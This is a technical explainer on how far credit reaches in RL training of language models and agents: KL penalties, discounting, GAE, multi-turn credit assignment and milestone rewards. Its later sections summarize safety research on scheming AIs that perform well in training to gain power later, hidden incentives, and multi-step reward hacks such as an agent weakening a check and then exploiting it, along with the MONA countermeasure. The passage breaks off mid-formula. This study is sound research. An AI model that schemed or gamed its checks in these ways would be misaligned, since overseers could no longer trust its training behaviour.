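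Tang and Munos found less difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH. With β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and an estimate with the correct order reached about the same training reward at the same divergence. They suspect this is because the model stayed close to its reference, where the two orders give nearly equal divergences. They expect that the choice between the two may start to matter in long reasoning runs, as models move further from the reference. K1 in the loss gave the least reward for its divergence at any β.

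Whether K1 works in the reward also depends on how the trainer computes advantages. When Yao and colleagues combined it with GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, training collapsed on all three models they used. They attribute the collapse to the curved objective that this division creates, which also distorts any penalty already mixed into the reward. A simpler effect may also contribute. If every response in a group is correct, their scores differ only in the penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to normal size no matter how small β is.

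Their own method computes GRPO's advantage from the reward alone and then subtracts β(dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + d_T) at each token. The trainer already has these log-ratios, so this costs almost nothing. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts:

| Model and test | No penalty | Penalty in loss | Later divergence included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
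| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The larger model gained a lot, but the smaller one did worse than with the penalty in the loss. AIME is a small test, and Yao and colleagues' error margins come from resampling, which doesn't capture variation between training runs. So the result is promising for the larger model, but it isn't strong evidence.

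### Is later divergence worth the noise?

Some developers deliberately leave out later divergence. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes the omitted term as high-variance and calls dropping it standard practice. The best evidence on whether to drop it comes from *on-policy distillation*, in which a small model writes responses and learns to match a larger model's probabilities for them. The larger model is the reference, and the only objective is to reduce divergence from it.

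In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the worst-case variance of the two gradient estimates. If the log-ratios and token gradients are bounded, the variance of the own-token estimate grows at most as T², where T is the response length, while their bound for the full estimate grows as T⁴. The argument that *To Critic Or Not To Critic* uses for rewards given at every step tightens the second bound to T³, but the full estimate could still be far noisier for long responses. In a small simulated task, Fu and colleagues weighted later divergence by γ per step and found that larger values of γ generally made the gradient noisier. With γ = 1, the policy drifted instead of moving steadily to its target.

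Tang and Munos got the opposite result when they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one. The full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best own-token version, and it did better still after they removed the terms for earlier tokens or subtracted a baseline. This comparison keeps the order of the models fixed, so it is the clearest evidence that later divergence can be useful. But they measured success by the divergence of whole responses, which is what the full gradient targets. An engineer may care more about accuracy.

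*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that the full gradient favours tokens whose continuations bring the two models into agreement, even if the larger model would not have preferred those tokens at that point. Dropping later divergence removes this preference, and weighting later divergence by a factor below 1 gradually weakens it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that this weighting changes the objective, unlike subtracting a baseline.

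### A limit on total change

Because the penalty builds up over a response, one might expect it to make distant rewards count for less. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective shows that it doesn't. Let V(s) be the best achievable value from state s, meaning the expected reward minus β times the divergence still to come. At the end of the response, V is just the reward R. One token earlier, the model chooses its next-token probabilities to balance the value of each continuation against the cost of departing from the reference. The solution is

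V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

where Q(s, a) is the value of the state after adding token a. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) proves this by working backwards from the last step, for a model that builds molecules, and *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) uses the same policy formula for language models. Substituting each value into the one before it gives a result that *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives with the model that generated the samples as the reference:

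V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(R/β) | s ]

This formula does not depend on how many tokens remain. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 30% of the time after token A and 10% of the time after token B. With β = 0.05 and a reward of 0 or 1, the two values are about 0.94 and 0.88. The ratio of A's probability to B's is then three times as large under the optimal policy as under the reference, whether the answer comes 10 or 10,000 tokens later.

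The penalty limits the total change. Yao and colleagues show that at the optimum, the reward minus β times the response's log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, the log-ratios of two responses can therefore differ by at most 1/0.05 = 20 nats. At least one response must have a log-ratio of zero or less, since otherwise the trained model's probabilities would add up to more than 1. So no response has a log-ratio above 20, and the average log-ratio, which is the divergence, can't exceed 20 either. Spread evenly, 20 nats is 0.02 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, or 0.002 over 10,000.

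The optimal policy often needs much less than this. If the reference succeeds 30% of the time, choosing only its successful responses takes about 1.2 nats. The limit starts to matter when successes are rare. If the reference succeeds once in 485 million (e²⁰) responses, the optimal policy succeeds only half the time.

The model can also concentrate its divergence in a few tokens. Always making a choice that the reference model makes 1% of the time adds 4.6 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.23. This is worthwhile if the choice raises the success rate by more than 23 percentage points, however late the success arrives. A slight change of style that adds 0.05 nats at every token adds 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, which reduces the reward by 2.5, more than a correct answer can earn. The penalty therefore grows with the length of the response for a change made at every token, but not for a single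 early decision.

These figures apply to the optimum of the stated objective, with the divergence summed over the response. As *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes, averaging over a fixed length H gives 1/H of the sum. A trainer that averaged the penalty over 1,000 tokens but left the reward unchanged would raise the limit from 20 nats to 20,000. GRPO averages both terms, which avoids this change of scale, but its limit still differs because it uses K3 and rescales the reward.

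### When λ keeps the cost and loses the reward

In PPO with the penalty in the reward, the weights of generalized advantage estimation apply to the penalty as well. Suppose γ = 1 and the critic predicts the same value v everywhere. The predictions cancel, and a token followed by n others has the advantage

Aₜ = λⁿ(R − v) − β(dₜ + λdₜ₊₁ + … + λⁿdₜ₊ₙ)

With λ = 0.95, divergence in the next few tokens keeps most of its weight, while a reward 1,000 tokens away has almost none. Suppose a token 1,000 tokens before the end immediately adds 0.1 nats of divergence and raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.005 and the expected reward rises by 0.6, so the token greatly increases the objective. In the estimated advantage, however, the gain shrinks to 3 × 10⁻²³ while the penalty stays at about 0.005, so training makes the token less likely.

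Early tokens in such a run respond almost entirely to the penalty. Yuan and colleagues point out that the penalties are essentially zero when training starts, so the effect isn't visible at first. The reward then begins to change what the model writes in the last hundred tokens or so. Because all positions share the same weights, this also changes how the model writes the beginning of a response, and the penalty pulls the beginning back towards the reference. The actual problem is the combination of λ with an uninformative critic, but the results might suggest that β is too high.

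An accurate critic removes the imbalance, but here it has to predict the final reward minus the penalty for later divergence. The useful token's average advantage is then about +0.595 at any λ. A partly trained critic may not help much, because nearby penalties are easier to learn from than a reward at the end, particularly if the critic's training targets also use λ = 0.95. Setting λ = 1 gives the reward and the penalties equal weight whatever the critic predicts. GRPO with the KL penalty in the loss has the reverse imbalance, because early tokens are not penalized for later divergence.

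### Training with β = 0

Some reasoning recipes have dropped the penalty. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO as an argument for doing so, on the grounds that the model can explore more freely and the trainer saves the memory a reference model needs. They also note that Prime-RL, an open-source training library, seems to have removed its KL loss term. But DeepSeek-R1's recipe used K3 in the loss, and several popular libraries still offer the penalty in either place. So β = 0 is an accepted choice for reasoning models, but these examples don't show what share of current recipes use it.

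No single choice worked best in every experiment. Yao and colleagues found that GRPO without a penalty beat GRPO with a penalty in the loss on all six benchmarks for a 30-billion-parameter model, but did worse on all six for a 4-billion-parameter model. On a code-reasoning task, Shah and colleagues got their best results without a penalty. But when they trained asynchronously, so that responses came from versions of the model several updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable. Earlier work they cite reports that periodically replacing the reference with a newer copy of the model can also close that gap.

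Setting β to 0 removes the penalty for divergence at every distance, along with the 20-nat limit, but doesn't change how far the final reward reaches. Only measures such as PPO's cap on each update then slow the model's movement away from its starting point.

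## Horizon measured in environment steps

One can also count an agent's horizon in environment steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, separates three properties that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how many tokens a model can attend to at once, and whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. The reach of credit, or how far back a reward can affect the model's earlier outputs, is a fourth property. The *Verlog blogpost* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework that shows the model only its latest few turns. In a 190-step game, the final reward can still change the probability of what the model wrote at step 1, even though the model can no longer see that step when the game ends.

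### Text that the model did not write

The policy gradient has no term for a tool's reply, so the training code has to mask the tool's tokens out of the loss. The mask is needed because the transcript is a single sequence of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every one, including the tool's. Without the mask, a successful episode would train the model to produce the error messages and file listings it contained, and the agent might learn to invent tool output. *Agent Lightning* (2025) avoids custom masks by storing each turn as a separate training sample, with everything before the model's output as the prompt.

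Tool output can add to the distance between a model's actions even when it is masked from the loss. If generalized advantage estimation (GAE) runs over the whole transcript with λ = 0.95, a 1,000-token test log between two outputs multiplies the credit that crosses it by about 5 × 10⁻²³. The credit an action receives for later events then depends on how much text a tool printed in between. Verlog skips the environment's tokens when it computes advantages, so the length of a log does not affect this discounting.

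### Where one episode ends and the next begins

Suppose the bug-fixing agent earns a reward at every step, equal to the change in the number of passing tests. At step 10 it starts rewriting a function and breaks three tests. At step 12 it finishes the rewrite, and those three tests and two others now pass. The rewards for steps 10 to 12 are −3, 0 and +5, so with a discount of γ per step, the return for step 10 is −3 + 5γ².

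| Boundary | γ between steps | Return for step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is its own episode | 0 | −3 |
| Later steps count at a discount | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| Later steps count at a discount | 0.9 | +1.05 |
| The whole trajectory is one episode | 1 | +2 |

Below γ ≈ 0.77, the return is negative and the rewrite looks like a mistake. Making each step its own episode has the same effect as setting γ to 0 between steps, so these boundaries are all points on one scale. In the example from the background, single-step episodes reduce the objective horizon to 400 tokens. A discount between 0 and 1 also shortens it, but gradually.

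If the only reward comes from the final test suite, treating each step as a separate episode leaves the first 49 steps with no reward. A developer who wants separate episodes needs a grader for every step, and the grader has to give credit for a half-finished rewrite.

Turns stored as separate samples can still belong to one episode. Verlog stores them separately to avoid fitting hundreds of turns into one context window, but it computes advantages across turns, so a late reward can raise the probability of an early output.

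Published systems use different horizons. *EPO* (2025) uses γ = 1 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a science simulator, so every turn receives the final reward undiscounted. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives each turn the discounted sum of rewards from that turn onward. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) places each turn's reward on the turn's final token, so all tokens in the turn can receive credit for it.

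In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, GRPO trained terminal agents that ran for up to 64 turns, so it can work on multi-turn problems with a single reward at the end. *GEM* (2025), which introduces a collection of training environments, is too strong for this case when it calls algorithms such as GRPO "fundamentally inapplicable" to full multi-turn problems. But GRPO's usual form gives each episode one score, which can't represent rewards that arrive at different distances from each action. *GEM* instead gives each turn its own return, with any discount, and normalizes the returns over the batch.

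Kernel writing suits a discount between turns because a model revising a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, produces a complete program at each turn, which the trainer can test and time. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) trains a model on this task, crediting each turn for its own kernel and, at a discount, for the kernels that follow. A slow draft can therefore earn credit for a fast version that it made possible. If the discount were 0.5, a kernel three turns later would count for an eighth of its score. The trained model produced correct kernels 82% of the time, compared with 56% for the starting model, and average speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of a standard PyTorch implementation. These gains reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't show how much the discount contributed.

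### The same discount in two units

A discount of 0.99 per token is far harsher than one of 0.99 per step. If a step contains L tokens, a per-step discount and a per-token discount match when

γ_step = (γ_token)ᴸ

For the bug-fixing agent, with its 50 steps of 400 tokens each, this gives:

| Setting | Equivalent per step | Equivalent per token | 1/(1−γ), approximately | Final reward's weight at the first step |
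|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per step | 0.99 | 0.999975 | 100 steps, or 40,000 tokens | 0.61 |
| 0.95 per step | 0.95 | 0.99987 | 20 steps, or 8,000 tokens | 0.08 |
| 0.9999 per token | 0.96 | 0.9999 | 25 steps, or 10,000 tokens | 0.14 |
| 0.99 per token | 0.018 | 0.99 | 0.25 steps, or 100 tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ |

The conversion is exact only if all steps have the same length. In real episodes, where lengths vary, the unit determines whether the discount penalizes extra steps or extra tokens. With a discount of 0.99 per step, one more test run reduces the value of success by 1%, so an agent with a 60% chance of success gains from the run if it raises that chance above 60.6%. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a 400-token run would have to raise the chance about 56-fold, which is impossible from 60%.

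A per-step discount does not depend on how many tokens the agent generates within a step. A 4,000-token deliberation discounts later rewards no more than a 40-token command does, and an agent can avoid some of the discount by putting several commands in one output. That may be what the developer wants. Chen and colleagues chose a per-step discount specifically to encourage their agents to finish in fewer steps.

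### Separate discounts within and between actions

Developers can assign credit to each token without discounting at each token. Policy optimization with action decomposition, a method from 2024, applies the discount only between actions. For every token but the last in an action, the target value is the value of the text one token later, with no discount. For the last token, it is r + γV(next state). Because there is no discount within the action, the value at the first token is also r + γV(next state) on average, as it would be if the whole action were a single choice.

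Discounting at every token would instead give an action of L tokens the value γᴸ⁻¹r + γᴸV(next state). "Open the door" would then have a lower value than "open door", although both have the same effect on the environment. The difference becomes large in long outputs.

Verlog extends this separation to λ. Within a turn, γ and λ are both 1. Between turns, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. Suppose the only reward r comes at the end of the last turn. Chen and colleagues show that a token in the second-to-last turn then has the advantage

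A = 0.99 · (0.95r + 0.05V_next) − V_now

where V_next is the critic's prediction at the first token of the last turn and V_now is its prediction at the current token. If r = 1, V_next = 0.6 and V_now = 0.5, the advantage is about 0.47. The predictions inside the last turn cancel, so the critic's later predictions matter only where a turn starts. For the bug-fixing agent that would be about 50 places instead of 20,000. Verlog also gives the first token of each turn extra weight when it trains the critic.

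With a discount factor of 0.99 and a λ of 0.95 per step, credit shrinks by a factor of about 0.94 each step and halves roughly every 11 steps. The first of 50 steps gets about 5% of the final reward directly and depends on the critic for most of the rest. If the λ of 0.95 applied per token instead, it would leave about 10⁻⁹ of the credit after a single 400-token step. Only the discount factor shortens the objective's horizon, because λ just changes how the trainer estimates the objective.

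A batching choice can shorten the estimator horizon much further. On BabyAI, a navigation game, Verlog collects eight turns at a time from episodes that can last 128 turns. If the episode hasn't ended after those eight turns, the critic's prediction replaces the rewards that would have followed. An observed reward therefore can't affect the credit given to actions more than eight turns earlier, whatever the value of λ. Chen and colleagues found that training with longer windows often worked better but processed fewer tokens per second. Because so much credit depends on the critic, they also train it alone before the policy starts to learn.

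On Crafter, a survival game with episodes of 70 to 400 steps, Verlog raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 5.80 to 10.44. Most of the gain came from skills the model already had. It went from rarely placing a furnace to placing one in almost every episode, but it never learned to make an iron sword. If no training episode included a sword, a longer horizon would not have helped, because there would have been no sword reward to pass back to earlier steps. The abstract of *Verlog*, the accompanying conference paper, reports that the framework outperformed variants without separate discounts.

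The evidence from other systems is mixed. *VAGEN* (2025) trains agents that see images using Bi-Level GAE, which estimates advantages at both the turn and token level. Adding this method to the training of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its success rate on one task from 0.39 to 0.62, but its rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, stayed at 0.43. The Sokoban result doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that the method is a general improvement for any training run.

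*Turn-PPO* (2025) treats the entire output as the action and estimates one advantage per turn, though its objective is still the whole episode's return. It therefore can't distinguish useful tokens from useless ones within a turn. This tradeoff may be worthwhile, since Ren and colleagues found that most of the variation in one search agent's value predictions was between turns.

### Comparing steps across episodes

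Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, assigns credit to individual steps without a critic. Like GRPO, it samples several episodes of the same task and compares their final scores. It then finds steps in different episodes where the agent saw exactly the same observation, and compares the discounted returns that followed.

Suppose two agents stand in front of the same closed fridge. One opens it and completes the task five steps later, while the other walks away and fails. With γ = 0.95, their returns from that point are 0.77 and 0. Before normalization, opening the fridge has an advantage of +0.39 and walking away has an advantage of −0.39. Each return includes rewards through the end of the episode, so the comparison itself doesn't shorten the objective horizon, although the discount in this term favours quick success.

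GiGPO can make a local comparison only when another episode happens to reach the same observation. Identical observations can also hide different histories. For example, one agent in front of the fridge may already be carrying the right object while another is not. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) creates matches on purpose by branching several continuations from the same agent step. The continuations share a history, so the trainer can compare their scores fairly at the branch and doesn't have to generate the shared part again. The paper reports that branching gives better results than separate episodes while using a smaller sampling budget.

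GiGPO adds the episode-level and step-level signals in fixed proportions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the mixture from step to step. It measures an output's surprise as the average negative log-probability of its tokens, then divides this by the average for the episode to get a score c. The weight on step-level credit is 0.5 + 0.25c, capped at 1, so an output of average surprise (c = 1) gets a weight of 0.75. The remaining weight goes to episode-level credit.

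The reasoning is that surprise indicates a choice among several actions, where local credit is most useful. But a model can also be unsure only about wording, so the paper's proof needs a limit on how much wording can vary between outputs that carry out the same action.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave these results on ALFWorld:

| Weight on step-level credit | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
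| 0 (episode-level only) | 85.94 |
| 0.5 | 93.05 |
| 0.75 | 92.41 |
| 1 (step-level only) | 84.60 |
| Varies with surprise | 96.88 |
| Same weights, shuffled within each episode | 88.54 |

Every fixed mixture beat both extremes, which is good evidence for combining the two signals. The evidence for adapting the mixture is weaker, because the headline result comes from the best of about 60 checkpoints of one trained model, chosen using the same evaluation that produced the score. Its lead of 3.83 points over the best fixed weight amounts to about five of the 128 tasks. The shuffled result does suggest that it matters which steps get which weights.

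### Rewards for milestones

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, split an episode wherever the agent completes a recognizable part of the task, such as picking up an object. Their method, BEACON, detects these milestones from changes in the environment's state. An action that comes n steps before a completed milestone gets a reward of 0.95ⁿ times a fixed amount. BEACON then subtracts the average reward per step among episodes that reached the same milestone and adds GRPO's advantage for the whole episode.

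Suppose the fixed amount is 1, and one episode reaches a milestone in two steps while another takes four. The baseline is about 0.95. In the longer episode, the first two actions get −0.09 and −0.05, while the action that reaches the milestone gets +0.05 in both episodes. The method therefore discourages detours even when the episode succeeds.

On the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, they report these success rates for ALFWorld tasks, grouped by the length of the shortest solution:

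| Method | Up to 4 steps | 5 to 7 steps | More than 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.7 | 73.9 | 53.5 |
| GiGPO | 90.7 | 84.3 | 79.5 |
| BEACON | 96.8 | 87.0 | 92.9 |

BEACON's lead is largest on the long tasks, where it scored 90.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 64.7% for GRPO. But the comparison with GRPO probably overstates the benefit. The paper's average GRPO scores on ALFWorld and WebShop, a shopping simulator, exactly match those from the original GiGPO study at both model sizes, so Wang, Yan and colleagues may have reused them. In the granularity-adaptive experiments, episode-level credit alone reached 85.94% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for that older GRPO result. The newer run trained for longer and was scored at its best checkpoint, so differences in training practice can change scores by as much as many of the gaps between methods.

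In GRPO, a failed episode provides signal whenever another episode in its group succeeds. Wang, Yan and colleagues also argue that GRPO wastes more than 73% of its samples because failed episodes provide no signal, but in their own example GRPO gives every action in a failed episode an advantage of −2.50. A better measure of waste is the share of samples with an advantage close to zero, which was still around 55% for GRPO after 150 iterations, and about 10% for BEACON.

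They also found that up to about 40% of actions taken in identical states received opposite signs in different episodes. This is the usual noise from giving every action the episode's score, and it averages out over enough episodes.

The milestone reward has a much shorter objective horizon than the final reward because it stops at the next milestone. BEACON's episode-level term extends its horizon to the full episode. Removing that term lowered success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 23.4%, well below GRPO. Wang, Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent learning to reach milestones in ways that make the overall task fail. Another cause may be that nothing penalizes the agent for getting stuck, since segments that never reach a milestone get no milestone credit, positive or negative. On WebShop, where milestones track success more closely, the same change lowered the score only from 75.6%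 to 67.9%, still above GRPO's 56.8%.

The positions of the milestones matter too. Dividing ALFWorld episodes at five random points gave 74.2%, barely better than GRPO, while hiding half of the true milestones still gave 82.8%. The method therefore needs an environment in which software can recognize real progress. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding et al., 2026) applied milestone rewards to web navigation and raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%. That gain is relative to the original model, so it includes whatever reinforcement learning without milestones would have achieved.

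### Does length alone make training harder?

Long tasks often require harder decisions as well as more of them. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separate the two by building tasks that share the same decision rules and kind of reasoning and differ only in the number of actions needed to finish. Training became severely unstable as that number grew. Kim and colleagues attribute this to agents rarely finding a successful sequence of actions, and to the difficulty of telling which actions were responsible when an agent succeeds.

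If an agent makes the right choice 90% of the time and every choice has to be right, it succeeds 59% of the time with 5 steps, 35% with 10, 21% with 15 and 0.5% with 50. At 50 steps, about 96% of groups of eight episodes would contain no success, and an agent trained with GRPO would learn nothing from them. This makes it difficult to separate poor exploration from poor credit assignment in this kind of experiment. Separating them would require varying the number of steps while holding the success rate constant.

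The plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes giving the agent macro actions, which bundle several steps into one decision, and dividing the goal into subgoals. It reports that these two remedies made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle) and web navigation.

Macro actions reduce the number of decisions, but the objective horizon still extends to the end of the task. Bundling 50 steps into 10 decisions makes credit assignment easier because the final score is divided among only 10 choices. It raises the success rate only if the agent completes a bundle more reliably than the same steps taken separately. If each step still succeeds 90% of the time, the success rate remains 0.5%. Bundling also changes the objective if a discount applies to each decision. With γ = 0.99, the final reward is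 multiplied by 0.91 at the first decision instead of 0.61.

Subgoals shorten the objective horizon if the episode ends when the agent reaches one. Later failures then don't lower the return for the actions that reached the subgoal. If the agent instead gets a reward and the episode continues, the objective horizon is still the whole task, but some rewards come closer to the actions that earned them.

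*Act More, Decide Less* (2026) trains agents to choose how many actions to bundle. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, its method raised success by 7.0 to 31.3% and reduced the number of decision rounds by 7.4 to 78.9%. It matched the strongest baseline's final performance with 26.6% of the training steps. However, an agent that commits to a long bundle can't react to anything it would have observed partway through. For example, if it edits five files before running a test, it may have to undo all five edits.

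Another option is to start training on short tasks, which does shorten the objective horizon for a while. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified task in which the reward is 1 only if the first h steps are all correct. Training directly on the full length H requires a batch size that grows exponentially with H. Starting with a small h and increasing it avoids this exponential growth, and the paper proves that this curriculum is equivalent to full-length training with a reward at each step.

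The model in *h1* assumes that practice on shorter tasks does not improve the skill specific to a later step. More encouragingly, Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with shorter horizons often handled longer versions of their tasks without further training. The two are compatible because the decision rules in their tasks are the same at every length, so a rule learned in a short puzzle also works in a long one. The result may not carry over to a software project in which step 200 requires a skill not needed at step 5.

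*KLong* (2026) uses a similar curriculum, raising the time limit in stages, for research and coding tasks that take too long for ordinary training runs. Each increase extends the objective horizon because work that used to fall after the cutoff can now affect the score.

An agent can also learn to finish a long task without learning to finish it quickly. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) tested agents on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 actions, with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. Agents trained with GRPO gradually took more unnecessary turns, while those trained with the paper's own method stayed close to the shortest solution. The GRPO agents sampled their actions more randomly during training, which could account for some of the extra turns. A terminal reward with no discount also doesn't penalize extra turns, as long as the agent solves the puzzle before the episode ends.

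## Horizon measured in real-world consequences

Token and step counts don't measure how much of an output's real-world consequences a reward accounts for. A doctor might grade a 200-token answer about a drug by its likely effect on a patient over ten years, while a coding agent might write 100,000 tokens and be graded by a test suite that finishes in a minute. Measuring a horizon in real time requires knowing when the trainer computes the reward, which events can change it, and how far ahead the grader tries to look.

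| Set-up | Tokens written | When the trainer has the reward | Latest event that can change it | How far ahead the grader looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor grades an answer by its likely effects | 200 | within minutes | the answer itself | ten years |
| Test suite scores a coding agent | 100,000 | a minute after the last edit | the test run | not at all |
| Patient rates the same answer a year later | 200 | after a year | anything in that year | perhaps a little |

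The doctor's grade and the patient's rating both train the model towards advice with good long-run effects. The doctor's grade favours advice that she expects to work, so if she is wrong, training reproduces her mistake. The patient's rating takes a year to arrive, but it reflects what actually happened, including luck and effects of the advice that no doctor would have foreseen.

### What the designer calls an episode

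Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Such an AI would need goals that extend past the end of the episode, so it matters where the episode ends. The section *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes two meanings of the term. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, at the end of which the designer gives a reward. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for not optimizing.

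If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, nothing after 1 July could affect an update, so the incentivized episode could last six months at most and might be far shorter. Carlsmith counts only consequences that occur before the update and influence it, so a grader's forecasts of later consequences don't count. He admits this is awkward, since a grader who predicted consequences perfectly would produce the same updates as one who waited for them. His definition includes the patient's one year in the incentivized episode but excludes the doctor's ten years.

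The two kinds of episode can differ when one episode's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose a coding assistant gets one reward per session, and each session starts from the code the last one left. A quick patch succeeds 80% of the time on tidy code and 50% of the time on messy code. Tidying the code as well lowers the chance of success in the current session by 10 percentage points but leaves tidy code for the next. In the long run, an assistant that always tidies succeeds in 70% of sessions, compared with 50% for one that never tidies.

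The designer calls each session an episode. With an ordinary policy gradient, the reward from session 2 multiplies only the gradients of tokens written in session 2. The choice to tidy in session 1 therefore gets the 10-point loss and none of the 30-point gain, so training makes tidying less likely. The incentivized episode is one session, as the designer intended.

Carlsmith was unsure whether an agent that finds itself in a good episode, and so gets more reward than it expected, would have the habits that brought it there reinforced. For plain policy gradients, the baseline argument from the background shows that it would not. Tidy code raises the expected reward of session 2 by an amount that was fixed before the assistant chose anything in that session, and a term like that averages to zero in the gradient. The update in session 2 does depend causally on what happened in session 1, but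 it doesn't push towards tidying. Causal influence on a later update is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an incentive.

The result changes if the trainer adds the two sessions' rewards into one return. It also changes if developers run many copies of the assistant, each on its own codebases, and keep the copy with the best scores at the end. Copies that happen to tidy would then be more likely to be kept, even while the gradient was pushing every copy away from tidying.

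In another of Carlsmith's cases, a designer who treats each next-token prediction in pretraining as an episode has chosen too short a unit. A transformer's computations at one token also feed into its predictions of later tokens, and training adjusts the computations to help with those predictions too.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum, where the section appeared, objected that the incentivized episode is a confused concept and that some of Carlsmith's conclusions about goals past the episode are therefore invalid. The concept is unclear in some cases, including one that Carlsmith himself describes, in which a company rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the oversight is good enough, the best-rewarded policy might be to pursue long-term profit sincerely, so training would favour a goal that extends past the incentivized episode.

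### A test for hidden incentives

Researchers can also find the incentivized episode by experiment. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces small environments in which a learner can do better by changing its own future inputs. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and experience, and *revealed* if it would.

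Their reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating earns 0.5 less than defecting now but adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The trainer sets γ = 0, so training should credit each move only with its own reward. An agent passes the test if it learns to defect.

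A plain policy gradient almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and, every T steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The reward and the learners' discount of 0 stayed the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when T was small. The outer loop compared learners on results that their earlier moves had influenced, which was enough to reveal the incentive.

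Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the learner's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because of a correlation between successive moves. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so it is probably in the better row of the table. When they replaced the outer loop with a policy gradient on the sum of the last T rewards, cooperation appeared only for T above 1, which fits their view that two mechanisms produce it.

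The correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. Its estimate for cooperating comes largely from stretches of cooperation, when it earned about 0, and its estimate for defecting comes largely from stretches of defection, when it earned −0.5. As a result, setting the discount γ to 0 does not guarantee a horizon of one step. With that setting, agents in three of five runs kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, as did agents in two of a different set of five runs that Carlsmith reprints.

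Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. The trainer rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and T = 1, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

They also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed what users liked and which users stayed. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate faster and changed the audience more, but at equal accuracy they changed it more only when accuracy was above 60%. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation. These experiments used tiny learners in environments built to contain the incentive, so they show that an outer loop can lengthen a horizon but give little evidence of how strong the effect would be in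 a language model.

Developers of language models also have outer loops, because they train several versions and release the one they like best. Carlsmith expects such loops to be much weaker than gradient descent, and a rough calculation supports this. Choosing one of eight versions supplies at most three bits of information, which is too little to build an elaborate strategy but enough to favour one broad trait if the versions already differ in it.

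### Rewarding forecasts instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, deliberately shortens the incentivized episode to prevent multi-step *reward hacks*. These are strategies that score well, that the designer would not want, and that need at least two steps working together. For example, an agent might weaken a check in one step and exploit it in a later one.

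Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximizes the current reward plus the expected rewards to come. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, picks the action that maximizes

r_I + r_A

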